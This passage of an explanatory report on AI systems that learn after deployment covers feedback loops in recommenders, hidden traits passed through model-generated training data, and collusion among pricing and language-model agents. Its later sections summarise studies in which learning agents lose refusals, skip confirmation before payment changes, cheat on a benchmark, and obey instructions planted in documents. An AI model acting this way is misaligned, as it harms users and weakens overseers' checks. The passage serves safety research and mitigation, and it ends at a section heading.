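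The number of deployments matters because each one can change people's behaviour again. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) studies a learner that chooses, after each new example, whether to deploy its latest model or keep collecting data under the old one. If it deploys too often, the data can shift so much that the learner has difficulty converging. The refund shop's weekly schedule is safer in this respect than a five-hour cycle like Composer's, though customers may take longer than a week to notice a change.

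Convergence does not guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. In the recommender example, L is 1.7 and the bound is 1.02, which is useless because x always lies between 0 and 1. The actual distance is 0.19. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) warns that stable points may be poor substitutes for optimal ones when nobody can limit the size of the response beforehand.

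### Learners that shift their own data

In the recommender example, the engineers' procedure changes users by accident. A learner might also come to change users because doing so raises its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. They investigated which training methods lead a learner to do the latter.

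In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Training optimises only the immediate reward, so the agent should learn to defect, and with ordinary policy-gradient training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed, because selection favoured agents whose earlier cooperation had raised their later rewards.

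The refund shop could create the same pressure without noticing. Suppose it runs five versions of its agent for a month, each with its own group of customers, and keeps the one with the best ratings. Even if each version was trained only on single conversations, the one it keeps may be the one that made its customers easier to please.

Krueger and colleagues found a related effect in a simulated news recommender. They built the simulation so that showing an article always increases interest in its topic, so some shift in users' interests was inevitable. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained this way shifted interests more than equally accurate learners trained without it.

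To remove the incentive, they tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits the next one. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A company that rotates versions among customer groups should therefore still measure whether the customers change.

### Evidence from real users

These simulations show what can happen, but researchers need experiments on people to measure the size of the effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample had 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95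 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The switch had no detectable effect on partisanship or hostility towards the other party.

Switching the algorithm off for people already using it had no comparable effect. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. This estimate comes from a small subsample, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

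The result also shows a limit of the theory of performative prediction, which assumes that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. On X, the effect of a feed seems to depend on what people saw before, so restoring an old policy may not return users to the way they were.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that reranked 1,256 people's X feeds with a browser extension. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile political posts up or down for a week. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Time on the site, reposts and favourites did not change significantly, so a company that tracked only those measures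 would have missed the effect.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found effects closer to zero in four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, some people got recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched, and others got a balanced mix. The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos that matched people's own politics by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 points among conservatives, but opinions on gun control and the minimum wage hardly changed. Most effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates in one experiment.

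Sessions averaged about 23 minutes, so Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from long-term use or on a small, susceptible group. The earlier experiment, in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. Audits using automated accounts have produced conflicting results about YouTube's own recommendations. One that Liu and colleagues review concluded that the algorithm steers right-wing users towards extreme videos, while another found that it soon stops recommending extremist content to users who switch to moderate videos.

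Recommenders clearly change what people watch and follow, and sometimes modestly change their attitudes. If a system learns from clicks, a change in behaviour is enough to alter its training data, even if opinions stay the same. But none of these experiments isolated the effect of retraining on the changed users, so they cannot show whether the loop amplifies itself as in the recommender example. For chatbots, Meta's trial with heart emojis cannot show whether users' preferences had changed.

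### Measuring and limiting the influence

The most direct way to measure a system's influence is to keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on a version that does not learn. In the recommender example, users who stayed on the launch version would still have a taste of 0.32 when everyone else had reached 0.50. That difference is the effect of learning since launch. It does not include the launch version's own effect, which was to raise taste from 0.20 to 0.32. Measuring that would require users who had never seen sensational items.

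The X experiment suggests that the holdout has to start before people use the learning system, because switching the system off for them later may not undo its effects. The company also needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and four times as many for an effect half that size. Even then, users in the two groups may influence each other. For example, if the refund shop's customers trade tips online, those in the holdout may also learn to complain twice.

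An operator can also model the system's influence on people. If the video site shows one random group a 0.20 share of sensational items and another a 0.40 share, their tastes become 0.32 and 0.44. Dividing the difference in taste (0.12) by the difference in share (0.20) gives a response of 0.6. The owners can then penalize the recommender for each sensational item it shows, because retraining can respond to a penalty on items even though it ignores one on taste. A penalty of 0.06x, which is the harm each item causes through taste (0.1 × 0.6), would make retraining settle at 0.425. Reaching the best value of 0.3125 requires a penalty of 0.15x. The calculation depends on a correct estimate of the response. If tastes take a year to adjust and the trial lasts a month, the penalty will be too low.

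*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for more complicated cases. The researchers trained a network on users' past choices to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. They then penalised recommenders for choices that people would not have valued under two other sets of preferences: their original ones, and those they would have developed if recommendations had been random. The second set roughly approximates how people's preferences would change without the system.

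Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement but 6.33 on a combined score that also counted the other two sets of preferences. With the penalty, the combined score rose to 16.05 and engagement fell to 5.28. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it is 30 per cent, which a company would notice. The rise in the combined score is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. They also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would raise engagement. The method relies on assumptions about how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can fully check those assumptions on real people.

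Penalising change can also discourage influence that people would welcome. A tutor should change what a student finds interesting, and a collision warning should change how people drive. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same, which is what a penalty does.

Another option is to judge the system over a longer period. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can help or hurt. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses users' trust later, so judging over a longer period discourages it, which is one reason YouTube explored doing so. But some manipulation increases the system's reward only later. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first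 conspiracy video and gives it −100, but once converted he gives each later one +100. Converting him therefore loses the system 100 over one step but gains it 100 over three.

Surveys can reveal effects that a longer record of clicks would miss, as the thermometer question did on X. The video site could ask users every few months whether they are satisfied with how they spend their time there. But if the site trained its system on the answers, they would become part of the reward, and the system could learn to influence the answers too.

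### Which preferences should count

Once a system has changed what people want, the operator has to decide which of their preferences to judge it by. Before his conversion, Bob would want the recommender never to show him conspiracy videos, but afterwards he would want it always to show them, and may be sincerely grateful. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards, and each has a serious weakness.

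| Judge the system by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| What people want at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| What they want at the end | Rewards any influence that they later approve of |
| What they wanted at the start | Can lock in old preferences and ignore real changes of mind |
| What they would have come to want without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that |
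| What they want at each moment, but without altering how their preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Only the next step | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Whether every version of the person prefers the system to no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging by people's original preferences can have bad results, even though it may look safe. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, and once he is a poet he would hate it. Regularly collecting new preferences does not solve the problem either, because a person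 whom the system has already changed may ask for more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no standard is right in every case. They are cautiously optimistic, though, because people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of whose wishes count. The refund shop mostly avoids the question, since its rules determine whether a claim is valid, whatever customers have come to expect. The video site can't avoid it, but it could ask new users how much sensational content they want, ask them again after six months, and ask both times what they think of the change. If people approve both before and after, the site has good grounds to continue. If they approve only afterwards, the recommendations may have caused their approval, so the owners should not treat it as permission.

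## Deciding what to learn from other autonomous systems

A deployed system can learn from other AI systems as well as from people. The refund agent could train on another model's replies to copy it, or share memory notes or weights with the agents of partner shops. It could also adapt to systems that are themselves learning, such as AI assistants that write complaints for customers.

Copying is often the quickest way to learn a skill. Engineers call it distillation when they train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The overnight training described earlier was partly distillation, since a separate model supplied the corrected demonstrations.

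Sharing lets a group learn from events that are rare for each member. Suppose 100 warehouse robots each meet a certain kind of jammed shelf once a month, and a robot needs 20 examples to learn to free it. One robot alone would need 20 months, but if the robots pool their recordings, the fleet has enough after six days. Mistakes spread just as fast, so if a robot with a faulty camera reports that an aisle is blocked, all 100 will avoid it. Their agreement is no evidence that the aisle is blocked, because they all rely on the same report and none of them goes to look.

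Adapting to other learners helps systems coordinate. For example, two robots that often meet in a narrow aisle can learn which of them gives way. But each robot keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, so what the other has learned about it may be out of date.

### Hidden traits in copied data

Removing harmful content from another model's outputs may not be enough to make them safe to learn from. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence that broke a strict format, then trained a copy of the original model, without that instruction, on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the original. The researchers call this effect subliminal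 learning.

Harmful traits can pass in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give hostile answers to unrelated questions. They then had this teacher model produce number sequences and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the control models. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8 per cent, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned.

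The likely explanation is that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two moves is

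Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student therefore moves towards the teacher or, in rare cases, at right angles to the teacher's move. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The argument fails if the two networks start from different weights, because the student's J is then a different matrix.

Their experiments fit this account. Traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. No trait passed when a model only read the number sequences in its prompt, so a shared text memory is less likely than shared training data to carry a hidden trait.

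One of the riskiest sources of training data for the refund shop is an earlier version of its own agent. Suppose a bad update makes the agent dishonest, and the shop restores the launch version but keeps the bad version's correct-looking conversations as training data. Both versions share a base model, so training on those conversations could bring back some of the dishonesty. The shop should not train the agent's weights on any of them.

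It is still unclear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it less consistent in open-weight models, and their theorem covers only one small training step. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Testing for the effect is also difficult, because a teacher's trait can shift related traits in the student. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a test for only the teacher's own trait can miss these changes.

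### Cycles, high prices and conventions

Learners that adapt to one another may never settle. Suppose fraudsters use AI agents that learn which false claims get paid. They can fake photographs or report parcels as lost, and the refund agent can concentrate on checking either. Let x measure how far the refund agent favours checking photographs, and y how far the fraudsters favour faking them, with 0 meaning an even split. The shop gains in proportion to xy, and the fraudsters lose the same amount. If each side takes a small step in the direction that currently pays, then

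x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx,

where η is the size of the step. Each round multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the even split, by 1 + η². The two sides circle the even split while slowly moving away from it. With η at 0.1, the distance grows by 64 per cent in 100 rounds. The refund agent keeps adjusting to the latest frauds, but over a full cycle it does no better than if it had divided its checks evenly.

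Other learners settle on an outcome that harms someone else. Pricing is the best-known example. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs that competed repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that such programs can reach prices above the competitive level without communicating, although how stable those prices are depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

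High prices can last if learners place enough value on future earnings. Suppose two shops charge a high price and each earns €50 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns €100 that week, but the price war that follows leaves both with nothing from then on. Let δ be the value to a learner of a euro next week relative to a euro now. Keeping the high price is worth €50/(1 − δ), so undercutting pays only if δ is below 0.5. Keeping the high price is worth €500 when δ is 0.9, but only about €83 when δ is 0.4, less than the €100 from undercutting.

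*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience undermine collusion between pricing agents, because one impatient seller can break the arrangement. Many earlier studies used identical or nearly identical agents, so they may overstate the risk of collusion in markets where firms use different systems. They may be a better guide to markets where every firm buys the same one.

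Agents built on language models can also keep prices above the competitive level. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers. Some of them did this, including the model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected the structure of its decisions. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to guard against collusion.

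Groups can also develop habits that tests of a single agent would not predict. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes a game that Ashery and colleagues studied in 2025. In each round, two randomly chosen language-model agents pick a word from a short list and earn a reward if their choices match. Eventually the whole population uses the same word, sometimes one that an agent on its own would be unlikely to choose. Agreeing on a word is harmless, but other shared habits may not be, so an operator who runs many copies of an agent should test them together as well as separately.

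### A game with a tipping point

Some groups have more than one stable outcome, and early luck can decide which they reach. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Tipping Process* with eight agents, all running on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to collude. If at least four did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that abstained kept what they had.

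A colluding agent succeeds if at least three of the other seven also collude. If the probability of this is P, colluding pays 0.8 + 0.4P on average, which is more than 1.0 when P exceeds one half. If each of the others colludes independently with probability p,

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶ − 21p²(1 − p)⁵,

which reaches one half when p is about 36 per cent. This is the tipping point. Below it, colluding loses money on average, so agents that learn from results should give it up. Above it, colluding pays and should spread. Universal abstention and universal collusion are both equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

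Han and colleagues trained two versions of the model to avoid colluding, one with DPO, the method that learns from pairs of replies, and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The table shows the collusion rates they reported for a threshold of four. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming the agents choose independently.

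| Version | Collusion rate | Average payoff from colluding | Chance that at least four of eight collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 76.8% | 1.20 | 98% |
| Trained with DPO | 57.1% | 1.15 | 78% |
| Trained with GRPO | 35.7% | 0.99 | 31% |

Even the GRPO version is just below the tipping point. At that rate, about three groups in ten would succeed in a round by chance. All the agents see the choices and the result, so one success gives them a reason to collude in the next round.

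In the experiments, collusion rebounded in later rounds despite the training when the threshold was two or four. In one game with the GRPO version, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts tended to fail, and collusion often fell almost to zero. The size of the reward mattered much less than the threshold.

However, the game does not closely model real wrongdoing. An example prompt in the paper's appendix tells the agents that if enough of them join in, everyone's capital grows by 1.2, even for those that abstained. Under that rule, the tipping point rises to about 46 per cent. The prompt also describes the choice as investing in a shared pool, which sounds harmless. The results are therefore good evidence that observed payoffs can override a trained preference, but weaker evidence that agents will adopt behaviour they have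 reason to consider wrong.

A bargaining experiment by the same researchers had a more encouraging result. Eight agents negotiated over a number, such as a limit on night-time noise, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Over six rounds, agents without special training abandoned their assigned side more and more often. Agents trained with DPO to keep to their side abandoned it at a consistently low rate.

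In both experiments, the agents learned only in context. The researchers put a record of earlier rounds into each prompt and never changed the weights, so removing the record would probably restore most of the trained behaviour. But an agent that saved the same record to lasting memory would still be relying on it the following week, so the refund shop could have this problem even if it never trained the weights.

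### Learning rules that nobody wrote down

An agent should sometimes learn from the behaviour around it. A robot that starts work in a care home has to pick up local customs that no manual contains. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in simulated cafés, shops and other public places. Each place has a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Any agent that breaks the rule receives a penalty that everyone can see. A newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then must complete new tasks without breaking it.

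Claude Opus 5 did best of the models tested, completing the task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 per cent, but this rose to 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule. Most of the difficulty was therefore in discovering the rule rather than following it.

The stronger models' beliefs about the rule improved quickly over about the first 50 steps and then largely levelled off, although the models kept breaking the rule and being penalised. They learned most from their own penalties, less from those of other agents, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only after being penalised itself.

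Training a small model on similar rules raised its success on new rules from zero to 13.7 per cent, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. An operator who already knows the local rules should therefore write them into the agent's instructions.

It may be easier for current agents to copy a profitable action than to learn an unstated rule against it. This could explain why these results differ from those of the eight-agent game, in which agents readily followed their peers. The prompt in that game stated the payoffs and reported whether collusion had succeeded, whereas the model in NormGym had to infer a rule from scattered events.

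### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions, opened in January 2026 and offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembled a month of data on 148,000 of these agents and measured how closely each agent's writing matched its persona, the description it gives of itself. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity score fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh.

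The researchers also compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted post. For 71 per cent of 9,214 agents, the later posts matched the persona less well, and the average score fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift caused by social rewards.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. When the researchers paired content with the personas of randomly chosen agents, the median score was 0.491. The agents' own writing was barely closer to their personas than chance on the first day and slightly less close by the seventh, so the personas had little influence to begin with.

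A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of upvotes from that of other changes over the month. One change was a flood of automated commands for a token-trading scheme, which made up 96 per cent of posts on 9 February and 57 per cent of all posts in the dataset. If the comparison included these commands, they could explain much of the fall.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a stricter test. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups and checked whether each group moved towards the most popular posts in the previous group and away from the least popular. When they shuffled the votes at random, the results were almost the same. Agents' posts also moved no closer to posts they had commented on than to random posts from the same day. These baselines make this study the better guide to whether votes changed what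 agents wrote. However, it measured overall meaning and wording, so it could have missed a narrow lesson, such as a better way to phrase a scam.

People also direct many of the agents. The agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used posting regularity to classify 15.3 per cent of 9,838 agents as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as influenced by people, and left the rest unclassified. About 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, and four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the sample. An agent that changes its subject after a popular post may be following new instructions from an owner who saw the votes, rather than learning from the votes itself.

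The agents on Moltbook learn in context, so reading other agents' posts does not change their model's weights. Many run on OpenClaw, which stores their memories and instructions in text files that they can edit. Their lack of adaptation also cannot show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the posts.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a model on posts by AI agents. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent. But when they trained it on the same amount of text from Reddit, the score fell to 21.4 per cent, so most of the damage was not specific to posts by AI agents.

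Unsafe practices can still spread between agents through text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened among OpenClaw agents during a two-week trial. Twenty researchers took part, some deliberately trying to make the agents fail, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. The trial therefore shows that unsafe practices can spread this way, but not how often they would in normal use.

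### Controlling what a system takes from others

The refund shop can start by recording which system produced each training example or shared note, which version and base model that system used, and whether a person checked the example or note. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations cover the origins of models and data, because inspecting the data alone can miss hidden traits. If a version turns out to be bad, the shop can use these records to remove everything that came from it. None of these studies measured how much harm such records prevent, but keeping them takes little effort.

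Filtering can remove visible problems, such as false claims or private information, but hidden traits require other methods. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the transfer of these traits to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Masking these positions during training mostly removed the effect. But to find them, an operator needs to know what teachers with other traits would have predicted, which is difficult if the teacher comes from another company.

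Another approach is to limit how far the student moves from its starting point. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised students for predictions that differed from the base model's. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first third of training, then gradually reduced it to zero. Across five small models trained on number sequences, the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 3.0 without it. With mathematics solutions, the average rise was 0.85 points, compared with 3.32.

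The students kept most of their improvement in mathematics, gaining 22.2 points on average instead of 23.0, although one model gained 7.3 points less. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, and paraphrasing the prompts often failed to stop the transfer. The method also assumes that the base model is sound, because it keeps the student close to that model.

With shared memory, the operator can limit how far a note spreads before someone confirms it. The warehouse could give each new note to only five robots for a week. If a false note wastes an hour per robot per day, the trial wastes 35 robot-hours instead of 700. The robots could also share observations but not instructions. An observation such as "The aisle was blocked at 9.14" goes out of date, and another robot can check it, whereas an instruction such as "never use this aisle" may stay in force for months.

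Using several sources also helps if they make different mistakes. If three sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three copied the same model, the majority is wrong as often as that model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes consensus decoding, a method by Narang and colleagues that uses several datasets for the same task. If only a minority of the datasets carry a hidden trait, the method prevents the trait from appearing in the output. It does not prevent a model from learning the trait from an individual dataset, so the trait could reappear if someone used that model on its own.

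Finally, a learning rule can take into account that others are learning too. In the fraud example, suppose each side responds to the position it expects the other to take next:

x ← x + η(y − ηx) and y ← y − η(x + ηy).

Each round now multiplies the squared distance from the even split by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than one when η is between 0 and 1. With η at 0.1, the distance shrinks by 39 per cent in 100 rounds instead of growing by 64 per cent. This works only if each side predicts the other's step correctly, which is difficult with real fraudsters because they do not disclose their learning rules.

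Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed a related method called LOLA in 2017, in which a learner accounts for how its behaviour will affect the other learner's next update. They tested it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Ordinary learners mostly betrayed each other, while LOLA learners came to cooperate by copying each other's last move. This would be a good result for robots that share an aisle, but the same strategy could keep prices high among competing shops. An operator therefore has to decide which other systems its own should learn to cooperate with.

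## Keeping earlier training from eroding

Even if the refund shop controls what its agent takes from other systems, learning from its own work can erode the agent's earlier training. A language model's developer trains it before release to refuse harmful requests, protect private information and check before doing anything irreversible. Later learning can weaken these habits even when every customer is honest and nobody attacks the system. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such unintended, harmful change misevolution.

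The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason for asking. The assistant learns to comply when users object, so it also complies with the few who intend harm.

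No barrier inside the network separates the weights that produce refusals from those that produce other behaviour. Let g be the gradient of the error on this week's refund data, meaning the direction in which changing the weights would raise that error fastest. Let h be the gradient of the error on a set of safety examples. Training moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the size of the step, and this changes the error on the safety examples by about

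−η g · h.

If g and h point in partly opposite directions, this quantity is positive and the agent becomes less safe. This can happen even if the refund data contains nothing harmful. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that standard methods against forgetting aim to preserve performance on earlier tasks rather than safe behaviour.

### Four routes to misevolution

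Shao and colleagues looked for misevolution in the model's weights, memory and tools, and in its workflow, the sequence of steps one or more models follow to solve a task.

One study examined models that train themselves by updating their own weights. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents programming problems and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. Every model tested became less safe, although the invented problems contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. A separate agent that had taught itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

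To test the effect of memory, the researchers had a coding agent work through a set of software tasks three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for malicious code, with those strategies in its prompt. To test workflows, they ran a search program for 20 rounds to find the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems. The selected workflow generated three solutions and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful. The table shows how both agents responded to requests for malicious code. The last column shows the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt that told the memory agent to treat memories as reference only, and the workflow agent to consider safety when combining solutions.

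| | Before learning | After learning | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Another of their memory experiments closely resembles the refund shop. A customer-service agent stored its past cases and ratings over 100 simulated conversations, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten conversations. Its behavior was steady until it collapsed at the sixtieth conversation. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. A weekly average might give no warning of such a change, since one conversation was enough to start it. The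 timing is uncertain, however, because each test had only ten queries.

The evidence on tools is weaker. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases when they wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one. But the researchers did not compare these agents with agents that wrote a new tool each time. The agents may therefore have already been writing careless code at launch, and reuse may only have carried it forward.

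The before-and-after comparison in the coding experiment cannot show which stored strategies made the agent refuse less. Some of the drop in refusals may have come simply from filling the prompt with programming advice.

### Paired agents in SEABench

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to tie failures more closely to learning by pairing each learning agent with a twin that does not learn. Both are personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to invented emails, calendars, and financial and health records. The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. During the first five tasks, the learning agent receives feedback on whether it completed the task and can revise its own files. Depending on the sequence, it may change its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills, but never its weights. The researchers then switch learning off and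 give both agents five tasks that test safety.

Across three models, the learning agents completed 47.2 per cent of the safety-test tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins never did. That contrast overstates the effect, because the researchers started with tests that the twin passed, then revised each one up to five times to find a version that only the learning agent failed.

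A fairer comparison includes all the versions the researchers tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 per cent) and the twins failed 833 (24.3 per cent). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only eight percentage points, and even these versions came from a search for failures. *SEABENCH* therefore shows that learning can cause such failures, but not how often a real user would encounter them.

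In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default. Other agents wrote rules containing words such as "always", and these rules then took priority over the safety notice at the top of their instructions. Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 55.8 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for standing instructions and 37.1 per cent for memory.

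The written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, changed too, with the share of traces that kept an unsupported claim rising from 43.3 to 69.6 per cent. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads this reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor worked least well for tools, because an agent can reason harmlessly and then run a faulty tool.

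### How a single permission becomes a general rule

Many of these failures begin with a lesson that is correct in one situation but too broad for others. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied this with recent frontier models. An agent began one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. It finished the chore and wrote a note for its memory. In a new session, the agent received that note and a high-stakes task, such as changing where a company sends its payments. In each of these tasks, checking first would have revealed a problem.

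Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1 per cent of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it 66 to 81 per cent of the time and Opus 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. A judge model rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

Leaving a condition out of a note is enough to cause harm. Suppose the refund shop knows that one batch of kettles, which accounts for 5 per cent of claims, is faulty, and an auditor tells the agent to accept claims about those kettles without a photograph. If the agent records only "accept claims without a photograph", the rule is wrong for the other 95 per cent of claims. Even a correct note may not prevent this. When Liang and colleagues supplied the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of cases, because they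 inferred a general rule from the conversation.

Greater ability did not reliably protect the models. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions making legitimate repairs to outdated software tests and kept notes. They then took a benchmark that can be passed only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29 per cent of cases without notes and 74 per cent with them, while the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, hardly changed, from 18 per cent without notes to 19 per cent with them. Most of the models came from one company, and the researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to expose failures. Every session also loaded the notes automatically, and a system that retrieves only relevant notes might do better.

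Praise can have the same effect. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked an agent to read a document and carry out the task described in it, then thanked the agent for doing so. Later, users asked only for a summary of a document in which an outsider had placed an instruction. After 12 of the earlier conversations, one model's rate of following such instructions rose from 4.7 to 53.5 per cent on average. The outsider did not influence what the agent learned. The agent had learned to follow instructions in documents because none of the praise showed that the user's permission mattered.

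### Easy tasks that discouraged a useful tool

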